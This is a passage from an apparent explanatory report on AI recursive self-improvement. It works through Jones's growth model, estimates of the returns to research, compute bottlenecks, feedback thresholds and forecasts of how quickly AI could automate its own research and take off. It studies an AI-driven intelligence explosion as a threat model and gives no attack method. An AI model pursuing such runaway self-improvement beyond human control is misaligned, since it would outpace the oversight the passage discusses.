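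Even a modest rise in average IQ could produce many more people with very high scores. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If the average rose by 7 points and the spread stayed the same, the figure would be about 1 in 180, or four times as many people. That would require a whole population to use embryo selection. At present the effect would be limited to families who use IVF and pay for the test.

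The most obvious objection is that the plan is too slow. A child conceived in 2026 would be 25 in about 2052, so every country with the necessary computers would have to respect a halt lasting decades. In December 2023, two writers on LessWrong proposed editing the brain cells of living adults instead. That would avoid the wait, but it would require safely delivering many edits to billions of cells, and it couldn't change how genes had already shaped the brain as it grew.

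Raising human intelligence might also make the danger worse. MIRI wrote in *New Paper* (2013) that repeated embryo selection might be one of only two kinds of human enhancement powerful enough to matter for AI safety, but that it couldn't tell whether the effect would be good. A wiser humanity might be more careful, but extra talent could also speed up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety, because many people can work on capabilities at the same time, while safety may depend more on a few long lines of thought. This objection is weaker if a halt is already in force, because the extra talent couldn't legally be used to speed up the dangerous work.

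Cortese proposed raising human and machine intelligence together. At each stage, the AI would have to find a way to bring people up to its next level before it could improve itself again. This would prevent a large gap from opening between people and the AI, but the AI would have to wait for human biology every time, and any laboratory that skipped the wait would soon be far ahead.

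## How fast a self-improvement loop would run

A laboratory that didn't have to wait for human biology would pull ahead, but how quickly it did so would depend on whether each improvement made the next one easier or harder to find. Economists study this with a model of technological progress that Charles Jones published in 1995. Writers on AI have applied the model to software, and much of their disagreement about the speed of takeoff is about one number in it.

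### The growth model

Let A be the capability of AI software, and let R be research effort, such as the number of researchers at work. In the model,

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to have more people working at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling A halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve. The returns to research are the ratio r = λ/β.

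If the number of researchers never changes, the software keeps improving forever, but by a smaller percentage each year, because A^(−β) shrinks as A grows. With β = 1, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the one before.

Now suppose the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n. Then R^λ grows at the rate λ × n, which pushes growth up, while A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A, which drags it down. The two effects balance when

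β × growth rate of A = λ × n

growth rate of A = r × n

If A grows faster than this rate, the drag is stronger than the push and growth slows; below it, growth speeds up. With r = 1.2, A settles at 1.2 doublings a year, but only while the number of researchers keeps doubling every year.

If AI does all the research, better software also supplies more research effort. When a program needs half as much computation, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

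growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

with a different constant c. Growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β, which means that r is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. With β = 1, this factor is 0.87 at r = 1.2 and 1.23 at r = 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, the results soon diverge:

| r | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
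| 0.7 | 13.8 months | 39 months | 15 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |

At r = 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 46 months. That is impossible, so r must fall below 1 at some point as software approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how many doublings would happen before then.

In the model, a laboratory can also speed up without an explosion. If AI doubles research effort once and then adds nothing more, progress speeds up immediately, then gradually slows towards its old rate as ideas get harder to find. So METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before isn't enough to determine whether r is above 1.

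### Where the main authors fit

Chalmers's 2010 proportionality thesis resembles the case where r = 1. If every generation of AI is 10 per cent better than the last and takes equally long to build, progress is exponential. Chalmers thought the gains might grow, because small differences in design ability can matter a lot. He compared Turing, whose ideas led to the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. The example is suggestive, but it can't be used to estimate r because nobody can say by what percentage Turing was more capable.

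Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* made "returns on cognitive reinvestment" the central issue. His main evidence was human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew to roughly four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the later steps don't seem to have required vastly more natural selection than the earlier ones. In the model's terms, roughly constant effort kept producing gains, which suggests a low β. But evolution changes brains very differently from the way engineers write software, and the comparison depends on how one measures the distance between a chimpanzee and a human.

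In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described the speed of improvement as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power, which corresponds to R^λ, is the effort that people and the AI put into improving it. Recalcitrance, which corresponds to A^(β − 1), is how hard the AI is to improve, and it is constant when β = 1. Bostrom called the point where the AI starts to contribute more to its own improvement than people do the "crossover". Growth depends mostly on human effort before the crossover and mostly on r afterwards. He thought recalcitrance might be low at that point, for instance if a single missing insight had been limiting the AI, and he expected an explosive takeoff.

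Hanson's objection to UberTool concerns R, because one firm's AI would add very little to the world's total research effort. The whole economy might then accelerate without any one machine getting far ahead of the others.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that takeoff would be gradual, because people would build somewhat weaker AIs first and use them widely. In the model, R would rise gradually as AI took over one research task after another. Christiano defined this "slow takeoff" as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the usual rate. His view is also compatible with r above 1, in which case progress would accelerate smoothly but still become explosive.

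In 2025 Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth applied the model to a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software while the number of chips stays the same. They concluded that it was plausible. Their work shifted the debate towards measuring r.

### Estimates of the returns to research

When research effort grows steadily, software improves r times as fast as effort grows, so researchers can estimate r by dividing software's growth rate by effort's. The same method gives an r of about 5 for Moore's law, using the 18-fold rise in research effort that Bloom and colleagues calculated. This did not lead to explosive progress in chips, because a better chip doesn't automatically supply more chip designers.

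Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in 2025. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals were 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, so the first two include values below 1. In another 2025 analysis, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

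Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out what Ho and Whitfill's figures would mean if AI took over all AI research. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The calculation, published in September, has four steps:

1. On average, the three fields have λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39.
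2. Each doubling of software quality therefore takes 2^(−0.39), or about 76 per cent, of the time of the last.
3. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, because 2^(0.39 × 8.5) is about 10.
4. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks if r stayed the same and nothing else slowed it down.

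A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas Jones's model normally assumes that λ is at most 1. Past growth rates give a more reliable estimate of the ratio r than of either exponent. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is 1, β must be 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. This is still very fast, so the conclusion depends much more on r being above 1 than on the exact values of λ and β.

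The calculation also starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in speed when machines replace people. Chan and colleagues expect the extra workforce to be enormous. OpenAI's computers could generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and AI agents in one set of research tests used an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million artificial researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and many of those researchers would probably duplicate each other's work.

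It is also unclear what A should measure. The estimates of r are based on training efficiency, which is higher when less computation is needed to train a model to a given level. But the number of artificial researchers depends on how much computation it takes to run each one, and nobody knows whether the returns to research are the same for both. The true r could be higher, because a more capable researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. It could also be lower, because Ho and Whitfill's figures come from years when computing power was growing very quickly, and some of the progress they credit to researchers may have depended on that growth.

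### Experiments need computing power

Artificial researchers may be able to double their number with better software, but they still have to test their ideas on chips that take years to manufacture. A simple extension of the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that research effort combines labour L with computing power for experiments, E:

R = L^a × E^(1 − a)

The weight of labour, a, is between 0 and 1. If L rises with A while E stays fixed, R rises only as A^a, and growth accelerates only if a × r is above 1. With r = 1.4 and equal weights for labour and computing power, a × r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, as in the top row of the table. The formula may overstate progress, because it assumes that extra labour can always partly make up for missing chips. If every useful idea needs its own large experiment, a million more researchers will mostly be waiting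 for computing power.

Davidson and Eth reply that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Whether this helps enough depends on how large the experiments have to be. Suppose a new algorithm halves the computation needed to train any model. A laboratory can then run twice as many experiments of the old size. But if it uses the saving to train a frontier model twice as large, and an experiment is informative only if it is at least a hundredth of the frontier model's size, the smallest informative experiment also doubles in size, and the laboratory can run no more of them than before.

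Chan and colleagues, drawing on work by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, say the limited data available suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion in this case. But nobody has established that experiments must keep growing along with frontier models. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and artificial researchers might get better at this. They might also choose their experiments more carefully or find methods that need fewer.

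Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a related problem, which is that some algorithms help only very large models. They cite an estimate that efficiency in the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for frontier models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme version, where T is the computing power used for training,

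capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If T stays at 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A beyond 100 achieves nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. But the evidence may instead reflect which algorithms researchers chose to look for. They knew they would soon have more computing power, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that would exploit it. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would probably look for different ones.

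The supply of chips wouldn't stay fixed for long either, because better AI can raise economic output, which pays for more chips and more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this wider loop together with the one inside AI research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. The infinite result only means that the model breaks down by then, but the simulation suggests that the two loops can cause explosive growth together even if each would be too weak alone.

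### Time per round

In the standard model, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that this result comes from the particular formula economists chose. If A's growth rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of A, for example, growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity.

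The doubling times show why. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and the total never exceeds 46 months. In Ord's example, the doublings take roughly 6 months, 3 months, 2 months, 1.5 months and so on, and their sum has no upper limit. But the first ten take about 18 months, compared with 35 months at r = 1.2. A process that never reaches infinity can therefore be the faster one over any period people are likely to care about, so whether a model reaches infinity is a poor guide to how dangerous the next few years would be.

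Ord focuses most on generation time, the time each round of the loop takes. If a round can never take less than some fixed time, growth can't reach infinity at a finite date, no matter how much each round achieves. Training a frontier model can take three months or more. In the table, the tenth doubling at r = 1.2 takes only 1.7 months, so a laboratory that had to train a new model each time could keep up only by getting more than one doubling from each run. A laboratory could instead improve the same model repeatedly through post-training, which is usually much quicker, but nobody knows how far this can go.

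Ord also notes that these models mostly describe an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, since they are about how many researchers of a given ability the available chips can run. He regards this as a kind of lower bound, because an AI could also use its research to become more intelligent, and presumably would whenever this worked better.

### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating what happens after full automation and examine whether today's feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without any growth in the number of human researchers or the supply of chips. It requires

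r × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Training efficiency and research effort, including experiments, have both roughly tripled each year, so the economists estimate that r is about 1. In Epoch AI's data, multiplying a model's training compute by about 2.7 adds around 6.5 points to its score, and the economists assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The middle term must then be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point must make the laboratory's research about 15 per cent more productive.

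To see how close laboratories are, the economists compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude Mythos Preview makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. The economists think the engineers overestimated the gain, so the true figure is probably lower still. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

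The finding is sensitive to its inputs. Another estimate they cite has efficiency improving tenfold a year across the whole of training. If research effort still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they observed. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than it used to, which would reduce r.

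Staff surveys since then also suggest stronger feedback. At the threshold of 15 per cent a point, a 16-point gain would need to make research about ten times as productive. In the polls that METR saw, employees' estimates of their own productivity gain doubled to about twelvefold between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's most capable internal model. That doubling would meet the threshold if the two models were less than about five points apart. However, METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

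Even a loop that passed the threshold might produce only a short spurt. Suppose that half the cost of training goes on a process that AI is good at improving and half on one that it can't improve. If the first process became free, training would still cost half as much as before. Some programs also have little room for improvement. One that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

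*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches fills baskets quickly at first and then has little left to do. This fits the many reports of agents finding easy improvements. The comparison is less convincing if agents also improve their own reach, and there is some evidence that they do. In an Anthropic study, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

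Another possibility is that the loop accelerates only on tasks whose results a computer can check quickly. AI research would then speed up, with much less effect on the economy. Narrow skill might eventually lead to broader skill, for example if an AI that optimised learning algorithms found one that let models learn from very few examples.

Much of this uncertainty exists because AI companies don't publish the relevant figures. Both groups want companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI agents. Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare ways to slow the loop, because once it started it could move faster than ordinary lawmaking.

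### Forecasts of the date and the speed

Some forecasts are about when AI will be able to do AI research alone, and others are about how fast progress would be after that. Someone who expects early automation may still believe that r is below 1.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which takeoff is both early and fast. In it, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. The whole takeoff lasts about nine months, including several stages in which AI first matches and then surpasses human researchers.

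In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Clark wrote that he now believed AI research would be fully automated. He gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he has an interest in the technology's success, but he also sees internal evidence that outsiders don't, and he called his view reluctant. His forecast is about the date, so it is compatible with very different speeds afterwards.

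Chan and colleagues reach a similar date by extending METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. This length has doubled about every three months since 2024, and if this continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that take people several months. But the measurements come mostly from well-specified tasks, and the rejected research in Kirgis and colleagues' trial gives some reason to doubt that the trend applies to whole projects.

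Other forecasters have been much more cautious. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute (computing power combined with the efficiency of algorithms) would triple in speed by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, was 8 per cent. METR's later 1.9-fold estimate covers one company and uses a different measure, so it doesn't show whether growth will triple in speed, but it makes 8 per cent look rather low.

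The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, cites a 2023 survey that asked machine-learning researchers whether feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years if AI automated most research and development. About 53 per cent thought this at least as likely as not. They answered before coding agents were in wide use and before anyone had published estimates of r for language models.
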